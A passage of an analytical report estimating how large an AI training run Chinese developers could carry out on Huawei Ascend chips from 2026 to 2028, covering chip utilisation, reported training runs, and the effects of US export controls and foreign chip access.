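A month later, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Tang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) described a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, of which each token uses 39 billion. Such a model is harder to run efficiently because tokens have to travel to experts on other chips, and the other chips have to wait for those with popular experts. The team raised utilisation from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips to 30.0% on about 6,000 910Bs, where the cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second.

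| Change | Utilisation afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% |
| Recalculating or offloading only selected intermediate results to save memory | 21.9% |
| Overlapping communication with arithmetic | 24.3% |
| Relieving the ordinary processors that send the chips their instructions | 28.2% |
| Merging small operations | 30.0% |

The reported speed does not match the reported utilisation under the six-operations rule. At 39 billion active parameters, 1.46 million tokens per second is 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. That is 15% of the peak speed of 6,000 910Bs, about half the reported utilisation. The starting figures differ by the same factor of two. Huawei may count the arithmetic of attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other, which the rule leaves out. It may also assume a lower peak speed than the 376 TFLOP/s used here, in which case Pangu Ultra's 52% would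 be too high as well.

The 15% figure is better for forecasting the size of a run. At that speed, 100 days of training would cover 12.6 trillion tokens and use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the Pangu Ultra run. The sparse model still scores slightly higher than Pangu Ultra on the mathematics test AIME 2024 and the science test GPQA, with less than a third of the arithmetic per token.

Sparse models are also hard to train efficiently on Nvidia chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% utilisation for pretraining on Nvidia's B300, using the same six-operations rule, or 18% after allowing for the slow period after each restart. The comparison is rough because the models and clusters differ, but it suggests that Ascend's utilisation is moderately lower than Nvidia's when Huawei's own engineers do the tuning.

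### DeepSeek's attempt to train R2

DeepSeek had a much worse experience. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Ascend after the success of its R1 model that January. According to insideHPC's *Report: DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), the newspaper's three sources said DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems while training R2, R1's planned successor. It then used Nvidia chips for training and Ascends only for inference.

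The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* adds that DeepSeek could not complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site. *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips*, a repost of the newspaper's text, attributes that detail to two people. The many outlets that carried the story were repeating one report.

DeepSeek probably tried Ascend and went back to Nvidia. The accounts do not establish how many Ascend chips it used, which model they were, or what went wrong. "No successful run" could mean that runs crashed repeatedly, were too slow, or produced a poor model. Industry insiders complained of unstable chips, slow links and weak software, and SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes similar criticism of the software from Ritwik Gupta, a researcher at Berkeley. These complaints are about Ascend in general and do not explain what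 happened to R2.

Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. CSIS describes High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, as one of the Chinese trading firms most focused on data-centre engineering, and says it reportedly owned more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022. But that experience was with Nvidia hardware, and much of the low-level code would have needed rewriting for Ascend. Huawei had already finished Pangu Ultra by then, so the chips could complete a large run. Most plausibly, Ascend in 2025 worked well for models designed around it and badly for one designed around Nvidia's chips.

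### Models trained on Ascend since then

China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, provides the best evidence from outside Huawei, though Huawei engineers helped with at least some of the work. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025), which has Huawei co-authors, describes a series of sparse models with 105 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. The largest was trained on 8,192 Ascend chips.

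China Telecom's *TeleChat to Xing4* (November 2026) reports that the company pretrained a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. This seems to be the most powerful Ascend cluster that any developer has documented using for a training run, with about twice the peak speed of the cluster that trained Pangu Ultra. China Telecom has since released the weights of a version called Xing4.1-Preview, according to Faisal's *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (2026).

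Other 2026 projects used Ascend for less demanding stages of training. In June a Huawei-led team reportedly post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 910Cs (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines a pretrained model, usually with far less data than pretraining. The team updated all the parameters, so it had to spread the model over many chips, but this doesn't show that 1,000 chips, or even 10,000, could have pretrained it. In an article on the same project, Feng (2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*) wrote that Chinese chipmakers were doing well in inference but still struggling with training.

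Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, reported that more Chinese developers were experimenting with domestic chips for the earlier stages of training. The article discusses Zhipu's image model GLM-Image and Meituan's LongCat-2.0-Preview, but it covers Chinese chips in general, not only Ascend.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to try again by pretraining its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026). Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) specifies the Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the news to STAR Market Daily, which cited unnamed industry sources, and the other two accounts probably rest on the same reporting.

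| Model | Parameters (active) | Ascend chips | Stage on Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, 2025 | 135 billion (all) | 8,192 | pretraining and later stages |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | 718 billion (39 billion) | about 6,000 | pretraining and later stages |
| DeepSeek R2, 2025 | unknown | unknown | reported failure |
| TeleChat3-MoE, 2025 | up to 1.1 trillion | up to 8,192 | all stages |
| DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 1,000 | post-training only |
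| Xing 4, 2026 | 285 billion (17 billion) | 8,192 | pretraining |
| DeepSeek V5, 2027 | unknown | unknown | pretraining planned |

### Where the speed goes

Part of the loss comes from the chip's design. According to *TeleChat to Xing4*, the 910C is strong at multiplying matrices but comparatively weak in memory bandwidth and in vector arithmetic, the simpler number-by-number operations between the multiplications. Every layer adds more of these operations, so China Telecom used 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrow ones, which raised training speed by about 10%. A developer who moves a finished model design from Nvidia chips to Ascend doesn't get this gain.

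Long sequences reduce useful speed much further. In a test on 1,024 chips, China Telecom needed 31.8 seconds to process 16 sequences of 262,144 tokens each. By the six-operations rule, that speed is only 2 to 4% of peak, depending on whether each "chip" is a whole 910C or one of its two dies. This understates how much of the hardware's capacity was used, because attention, which the rule leaves out, accounts for much of the arithmetic at such lengths. Developers usually do most of pretraining on short sequences. Pangu Ultra, for example, was trained on sequences of about 4,000 tokens for 12 of its 13.2 trillion tokens.

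Losses caused by software are easier to repair. CANN, Huawei's programming layer, contains a library of ready-made operations, a compiler and a communication library, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026). An adapter translates programs written in PyTorch, the most common framework for AI models, into CANN operations. If CANN has no fast version of an operation, engineers must write one or accept a slower run. The same study found that the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, supported only some of the Nvidia version's features, and that support varied between releases. The study covers inference, but training also relies on CANN.

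Liu and colleagues give an example involving the chips' firmware. Ascends save power by slowing their clocks when operations are very short, since this usually means the chip has little to do. Sparse models have many short operations, so the chips slowed down in the middle of training. Changing the firmware made runs on 4,096 chips 25 to 30% faster. A developer without Huawei's help might not have found the cause, and probably could not have changed the firmware.

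Some efficiency losses grow with the size of the cluster. The CPUs in each server run other tasks besides supplying the Ascend chips with work, and when one CPU falls behind, thousands of chips may wait for it. Liu and colleagues reserved CPU cores for training, which improved performance by 1 to 2% in small tests and 10 to 15% in large configurations. Reducing interference from monitoring programs added another 3 to 5%.

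Network speed has a similar effect. Blablová and Rahman point out that Nvidia's NVLink is more than ten times as fast as PCIe 4.0, the standard link used with the 910C outside Huawei's newer systems. China Telecom kept the most frequent exchanges inside each SuperPoD, where links are fast, and sent only combined results between SuperPoDs. This spread the memory needs over enough chips that the team no longer had to divide the model's layers into stages, and training ran 14% faster.

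When developers move a model to Ascend, small differences in rounding or software can make training go wrong. Before one large run, Liu and colleagues found that the training error diverged between two makes of hardware. They traced this to a difference in how a framework applied weight decay, a routine correction to the parameters.

The 950's FP8 format will also raise training speed by less than it raises peak speed, because it speeds up only the matrix multiplications. Suppose they take 60% of the time in each step of a 16-bit run at 30% utilisation. Doubling their speed shortens the step by 30%, so training is about 1.4 times as fast and utilisation falls to about 21% of the new peak.

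Chip failures are the least documented cause. Suppose each chip fails once in 50,000 hours (nearly six years), and the whole cluster loses 15 minutes to reloading and repeated work after each failure. A cluster of 10,000 chips would fail every five hours of running and lose about 5% of its time. With 100,000 chips, it would fail every half hour of running and lose a third of its time. Recovering faster, for example by keeping spare chips ready and restarting only the affected part of the cluster, would greatly reduce these losses.

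### Will forced use improve the software?

Nvidia's software improved partly because many developers used it and reported or fixed its faults. Export controls restrict Nvidia's sales, which may push Chinese developers to do the same for Ascend. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe such an exchange between DeepSeek, which cannot buy enough chips, and Huawei, which has no leading AI laboratory to test its chips and prove their worth. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its low-level programs, including those for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. Shan and Patel say the Huawei ecosystem is already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027.

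There is good evidence that training on Ascend has improved. In its Pangu Ultra MoE project, Huawei raised chip utilisation by more than half without changing the chip. TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) reports that Huawei has also published the code for every main stage of training its newer Pangu model, so other developers can start from a working example.

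Pressure can also lead developers to avoid training on Ascend. The Chinese government has already had to roll back demands that companies train on domestic chips, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia when it could. A shortage of computing power may lead developers to improve their models instead of their use of Ascend. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax founder Yan Junjie named limited computing power as the main constraint on the company's M4 model. His team responded by redesigning the model to do far less arithmetic.

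Better software cannot add memory bandwidth or faster links, and some of the tuning will need repeating for each new chip. Ascend's utilisation will probably approach Nvidia's on clusters of the size developers already use. It is too early to call Ascend mature for pretraining, at least until a developer like DeepSeek completes a leading model on the 950.

### A range for 10,000 and 100,000 chips

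For a sparse model on 10,000 Ascends, a reasonable estimate of utilization is 10 to 30%, with 20% as the central figure. This counts arithmetic by the six-operations rule and includes time lost to restarts. Huawei's 15% from 2025 came from a well-tuned run, so an outside developer could do worse. But China Telecom's later work on firmware, processors and the network suggests that a good team could now do better. The 30% used in the earlier examples is therefore at the optimistic end. A dense model could perhaps reach 40 to 50%, but would need much more arithmetic to become as capable.

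No developer has published a training run on close to 100,000 Ascends, so the range for that size is an extrapolation. If failures and waiting each reduced utilisation by a further 10%, such a cluster would keep about 80% of the smaller cluster's utilisation. If failures took up a third of the time and the remaining work ran a quarter slower, it would keep half. This gives a utilisation of 5 to 24%, with a central figure of about 13%. Huawei has advertised 35% for its SuperPoDs, but its simulations tend to be optimistic. Even for the Pangu Ultra MoE cluster, which already existed, the simulated training step was 10% shorter than the real one.

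The lower half of each range is the safer assumption for FP8 training on the 950, measured against the chip's FP8 peak, because the published runs used the older 910 series.

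## The largest training run the supply allows, 2026 to 2028

Under mid-range assumptions, one Chinese developer could carry out a training run of about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the Ascend chips that exist at the end of 2026. That grows to 1.5 × 10²⁶ at the end of 2027 and 3.7 × 10²⁶ at the end of 2028. Each figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three, mainly because outsiders don't know how many chips one developer can keep on one job. The figures leave out Nvidia chips, which Chinese developers import when they can and rent abroad.

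### The roadmap at face value

A cluster running for 100 days at 30% utilisation performs 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP per EFLOPS of peak speed, equivalent to 2.6 million seconds at full speed. The table applies this figure to Huawei's two largest 2025 designs and to the chips that could fill them.

| Hardware | Peak speed, EFLOPS | Run of 100 days at 30%, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One Atlas 950 SuperCluster | 524 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
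| One Atlas 960 SuperCluster | 2,000 | 5.2 × 10²⁷ |
| All 320,000 950DTs forecast for 2026 | 320 | 8.3 × 10²⁶ |
| All 910Cs made by the end of 2026, in 16-bit | 812 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Output of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 | 1,979 | 5.1 × 10²⁷ |
| A fifth of that output | 396 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |

Huawei could not fill either the Atlas 950 or the Atlas 960 SuperCluster on schedule. All the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fill at most 61% of the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, and the Atlas 960 SuperCluster needs about as much computing power as Chinese memory will support in all of 2028.

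Chip failures would also make 30% very hard to reach at this size. If each chip failed once in 50,000 hours, as in the earlier example, one of the 524,000 chips in the Atlas 950 version would fail every six minutes of running. If each recovery took 15 minutes, the cluster would spend over 70% of its time recovering. A run on half a million chips needs a way to replace a failed chip within seconds while the others keep running.

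### The chips that could share a run

A developer could also use chips from earlier years. By the end of 2026 Huawei will have made about 1.08 million 910Cs, 650,000 of them in 2025 and the rest this year. Together, the 910Cs are two and a half times as fast as the 320,000 950DTs, even though the 910C has to train in 16-bit formats and the 950DT can use FP8. So the largest Ascend run that could start this winter would use 910Cs.

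Adding the 950DTs to such a run would raise the total by only a fifth, because they would have to train in 16-bit formats to match the 910Cs, at about half their FP8 speed. It makes more sense to treat the 910Cs as one pool and the 950DTs and 960s as another. The two newer chips both support FP8, and engineers can give the slower 950DTs a smaller share of the model so that the 960s don't wait for them.

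The newer pool overtakes the older one during 2027. The 320,000 Ascend 950DTs plus half a million H100-equivalents made in 2027 come to about 1,310 EFLOPS. Another million H100-equivalents in 2028 would bring the pool to 3,290 EFLOPS. These totals exclude the 950PR, which probably has no HBM, and assume that Huawei smuggles in no more memory after 2026.

### How much of the pool one developer could use

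No published figure gives the largest share of China's Ascends that one developer controls. Huawei's roughly 1,000 SuperPoDs of 910Cs went to more than 370 customers, which suggests that ownership is widely spread, but a few buyers are much larger than the rest. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If ten companies of that size split all the Ascends equally, each would have 10%; in an uneven split, the largest might have 20%.

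A company could not put all of its chips on one run. If it has a popular chatbot, it needs chips to answer users at every hour, and its researchers need chips for the many smaller experiments used to decide how to set up the large run. Half of its chips for 100 days seems a fairly generous allowance for the large run. In the middle case, a company holds 20% of the chips and uses half of them, a share of 10%. In the low case, it holds 10% and uses 30% of them, a share of 3%. In the high case, it holds 40% and uses three quarters of them, a share of 30%.

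Money also limits the share. At the September 2026 price of $37,000 each, the 131,000 950DT chips needed in 2027 in the middle case would cost nearly $5 billion, not counting servers, networks and buildings. A large internet company could pay that, but a smaller developer such as DeepSeek would probably have to rent them.

Only the government could easily bring about the high case. It already has a similar system for imported chips, in which a company that wants H200s has to tell officials how many it needs and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Officials could ration Ascends in the same way and give one project a third of the stock. This would hurt every other developer and the users of any services that had been running on those chips. A less drastic method would be to have several companies or state-owned carriers lend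 their clusters to one run for a few months.

Those clusters would probably be in different cities. Each site can hold a complete copy of the model and train it on a different part of every batch, but the sites must then combine their corrections to the parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per correction, each site would send 2 TB per step. If 50 billion of those parameters were active, the middle case's 108,000 910Cs, at 13% utilisation, would process a batch of 60 million tokens in less than two seconds. To keep up, the link between two such sites would have to carry roughly ten terabits per second.

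Long-distance fibre can carry that much, though a company would need to reserve a large part of a cable. The sites can also train separately for tens or hundreds of steps and then average their copies of the model. This reduces the traffic in proportion, but the model usually learns somewhat less from the same data. Distance therefore makes a run harder but doesn't prevent it. The largest documented Ascend run used 8,192 chips, so linking sites is likely to be the more practical way to reach a share of 10% or more.

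### Low, middle and high cases

The table counts the chips that exist at the end of each year, so each run would finish the following April. It always uses the larger of the two pools. The middle supply case follows the figures above. The low case assumes Huawei finishes no 950DTs with Chinese memory in 2026, CXMT's whole HBM ramp runs six months late, and its yield stays at 25%. The high case uses the top of the 2027 range and leaves 2028 output at a million H100-equivalents.

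| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool in one run | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Utilisation | 8% | 13% | 24% |
| Pool at the end of 2026, EFLOPS | 812 | 812 | 812 |
| Pool at the end of 2027, EFLOPS | 812 | 1,310 | 1,670 |
| Pool at the end of 2028, EFLOPS | 1,370 | 3,290 | 3,650 |
| Run starting at the end of 2026, FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 9.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Run starting at the end of 2027, FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
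| Run starting at the end of 2028, FLOP | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |

The middle and high utilisation figures are the earlier estimates for 100,000 Ascends training a sparse model. The low figure is 8% instead of 5% because the low-case clusters have only 30,000 to 40,000 chips and should lose less time to waiting and failures. Training in FP8 would lower utilisation. The middle case assumes that better software offsets this by 2027, which may be too optimistic for the first runs on the 950DT.

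The low and high columns are both unlikely, because each requires every assumption to push the result in the same direction. The high column is less likely because it combines a large share of the chips with high utilisation, and larger clusters have lower utilisation. A run on 30% of the 2028 pool would use about half a million Ascend 960s, and 24% utilisation would be remarkable at that size. At 13% utilisation, the same run would total 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the high supply case. A range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP seems reasonable for 2028.

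Even the middle case for 2026 allows a run more than eight times as large as Huawei's Pangu Ultra run, which used about 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP. China Telecom's 8,192 910Cs would also perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at 20% utilisation. Developers have evidently not come close to the limit set by the number of Ascends. So far, the software, the way the chips are divided and developers' preferences have mattered more.

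### Which input moves the answer most

Each row of the next table starts from the middle case for 2028, 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and changes one input.

| Input | Change | Run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool in one run | 3% to 30% | 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Utilisation | 5% to 24% | 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 6.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Length of the run | 60 to 180 days | 2.2 × 10²⁶ to 6.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Chinese HBM supply | low case to high case | 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 4.1 × 10²⁶ |
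| Smuggled HBM in 2028 | none to $4 billion | 3.7 × 10²⁶ to 5.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 950PRs in the pool | none to 750,000 a year from 2026 | 3.7 × 10²⁶ to 6.2 × 10²⁶ |

The share adds the most uncertainty to the result because it is the least known input. Doubling the share, the utilisation or the length of the run would double the result. Doubling the HBM available in 2028 would raise it by only 60%, because the chips from 2026 and 2027 would still be part of the pool.

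Run length is the easiest of these factors for a developer to change, but after six months the model's design is half a year old, and a competitor that waited could be using faster chips. As long as Huawei doubles the speed of its chips about once a year, a developer expecting a delivery of Ascend 960s may do better to start later.

The 950PR row applies only to pretraining, and even there it is generous because it counts the chips at full speed. Reinforcement learning reduces the total in every row because its utilisation is lower than the pretraining figures used here. If reinforcement learning took half of the 100 days at a third of the usual utilisation, the run would use a third fewer FLOP. Developers choose reinforcement learning because it improves a model more than the same chip time spent on further pretraining, so the model would not be a third worse.

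Export controls on memory tools therefore limit the largest run less than they limit total output. They could keep Huawei in the low supply case, which would cut the 2028 run by almost 60%. But the government could make up for that by raising one developer's share of the chips from 10% to 25%. The controls would still hurt the other developers, because the extra chips would come from their share.

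### Next to the largest known runs

Public estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It is still a useful benchmark, although leading American developers rarely publish their training compute and their largest runs have very likely grown since. At 13% utilisation, a 100-day run of Grok 4's size would take 55% of all the 910Cs in existence at the end of 2026, 34% of the newer pool at the end of 2027, and 14% at the end of 2028.

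On the middle assumptions, a Chinese developer using only Ascends would still fall slightly short of Grok 4's training compute three and a half years after xAI released the model. The comparison is a weaker guide to how good the models would be, because developers now get more out of each operation than xAI could in 2025, and several Chinese companies have built strong models with far less compute than their American competitors.

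### H200s: approved in Washington, held up in Hong Kong

All of this assumes that Chinese developers can use only Chinese chips, which was not true in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved US applications to export chips of the H200's class to China to case-by-case review. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 and faster memory, so one H200 does the work of about two Ascend 950DTs in FP8, and its software is better.

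*Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* puts the cap in the January rule at 900,000 H200-equivalents. It cites an average of forecasts by the Washington think tank CNAS that Huawei will make 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026, and concludes that the imports could roughly triple the compute that Chinese companies add. Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei is higher. By that estimate, 900,000 H200s would double the added compute and almost triple the supply of new chips with HBM, which matter most for training. By November, the US government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

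Few of Nvidia's H200 chips have reached a Chinese data centre. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). That month Beijing was preparing to let companies buy a limited number, possibly under 200,000 in total. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

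About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Companies can't simply run them there because Hong Kong lacks the electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 420 megawatts.

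Reuters' figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, or about 96,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each. That fits quite well with Reuters' report that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Most of the chips in Hong Kong may therefore be stock that Nvidia has not yet booked as sold, or the two sources may have overestimated the number.

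On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's sales forecast includes none. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Restarting would take time because, according to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity to its newer Rubin chips after making 250,000 H200s for China.

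Beijing has its own reasons to keep out most H200s. Chinese commentators quoted in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* worry that the chips would make the country's AI industry depend on a supply that Washington can cut off at will. Nvidia's sudden halt will have strengthened that argument. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Ascends, and a company with 100,000 H200s needs them less.

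If Beijing released the Hong Kong stock, the limit would rise at once. The 600,000 chips provide about 1,190 EFLOPS, nearly as much as all the 950DTs and other FP8 Ascends expected by the end of 2027. They also contain about 85 million GB of HBM3E, more than half of what Chinese factories are likely to supply to Huawei in 2027. CFR notes that the United States bans exports of this memory to China when it is sold separately.

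One company with its full allowance of 100,000 H200s could do a training run of 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, assuming 20% utilisation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a similar figure, 21%, for Nvidia's B300. This run would be nearly four times the size of the middle Ascend case for 2026 and almost equal to the one for 2028. Several companies actually have 10,000 H200s each, enough for a run of 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time.

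### Other Nvidia chips inside China

Chinese companies also hold Nvidia chips bought in earlier years or through other channels. IDC's market shares imply that Nvidia shipped about 700,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, when hardly any H200s had arrived. If those accelerators were mostly the weakened H20, their combined peak speed equals that of about 105,000 H100s. A company with a tenth of the 700,000 could do a training run of about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

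The H20's memory is as fast as the 950DT's, so it suits serving users and generating attempts for reinforcement learning, the two jobs that otherwise need the same chips as a large run. A company that moves those jobs to H20s can use a larger share of its Ascends for pretraining. Raising that share from half to three quarters would increase the middle estimate by 50%.

Smuggled chips could add more, but their number is very uncertain. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) claims that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell, Nvidia systems banned from export to China, but doesn't describe the signs. "Every" is probably too strong, since China Telecom trained its large models on Ascend, though few people would call those leading models. Export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens says in the article that the training may have happened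 outside China, in which case it might not have involved smuggling.

### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, renting chips abroad was the simplest way around the controls. A Chinese company could send its data to a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore, train on the newest Nvidia chips and bring home the finished model. US law restricted where the chips went but did little to restrict who used them over the internet. Owning such a data centre was harder for a Chinese company. In guidance from May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. Legitimate data-centre operators could continue their existing business.

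Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). At Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 per B300, that would buy up to 300,000 chips. A Blackwell chip performs about 4.5 PFLOPS in FP8, so 300,000 of them would match the computing power of the whole middle-case pool of Ascends at the end of 2027. The true number is probably lower, because some of the money would have gone on servers and networks, and some of the chips may have ended up in China.

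A developer needs far fewer than that. Thirty thousand rented Blackwells at 20% utilisation would perform 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, two and a half times the middle Ascend case for 2026. This gap explains why Blablová and Rahman expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they could get them.

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, with the stated purpose of undermining the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. Foreign data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries must identify who is using their chips (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Exporters also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees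 a higher risk of diversion. Johnson reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get these licences.

The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, Technopolis News reports. At $40,000 a chip, that would be 1.1 to 1.6 million Blackwells, which would have more FP8 computing power than the entire middle-case pool of Ascends at the end of 2028. This overstates the loss to Chinese developers, because Nvidia's revenue includes more than chips and the licences will also deter customers in those five countries who have no Chinese users. But if even a third of the estimate reflects Chinese demand, the rule removes more computing power in one year than Chinese HBM will support in 2027.

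It is unclear how well the rule will work. It relies on data centres and exporters to identify their customers, including indirect Chinese owners. Such checks can fail badly, as TSMC's did with Sophgo. The rule governs exports and transfers, so its effect on chips already in foreign data centres is less clear. It could also become part of a bargain with China. President Trump left for Asia the day it came out, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year.

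### How far foreign chips lift the limit

| Chips available to one developer | Run of 100 days at 20%, FLOP | Outlook through 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H200s, already delivered | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | stays available |
| 70,000 H20s, if a tenth of recent imports | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | stays available, better for serving |
| 30,000 Blackwells rented abroad | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | shrinks if the US enforces its rule |
| 100,000 H200s, a full allowance | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | needs Beijing's approval, and perhaps Nvidia's return |

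A developer cannot combine these runs with one another or with an Ascend run, for the same reasons that it cannot easily combine Ascends with Cambricon chips, so the size of the largest run depends on the best single option. In 2026 that was almost certainly a rented cluster of Nvidia chips, so domestic chip output did not set the upper limit on Chinese training runs.

The largest training run possible in 2027 depends on decisions by two governments. If the November rule holds and Beijing leaves the H200s in Hong Kong, there will be little new foreign supply, and developers will have Ascends plus whatever Nvidia chips they already own or can still rent. The middle Ascend case of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is then a fair estimate of the limit for a developer without good foreign connections. Releasing the Hong Kong stock would more than double that limit, as would allowing existing rentals to continue,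 if a developer could gather around 45,000 Blackwells under one contract.

By the end of 2028 the same foreign chips would matter less, because the middle Ascend case roughly matches a full H200 allowance. But if Chinese developers could still rent Nvidia's newer Rubin chips in 2028, a cluster of a few tens of thousands would probably beat any Ascend cluster a single developer could build.
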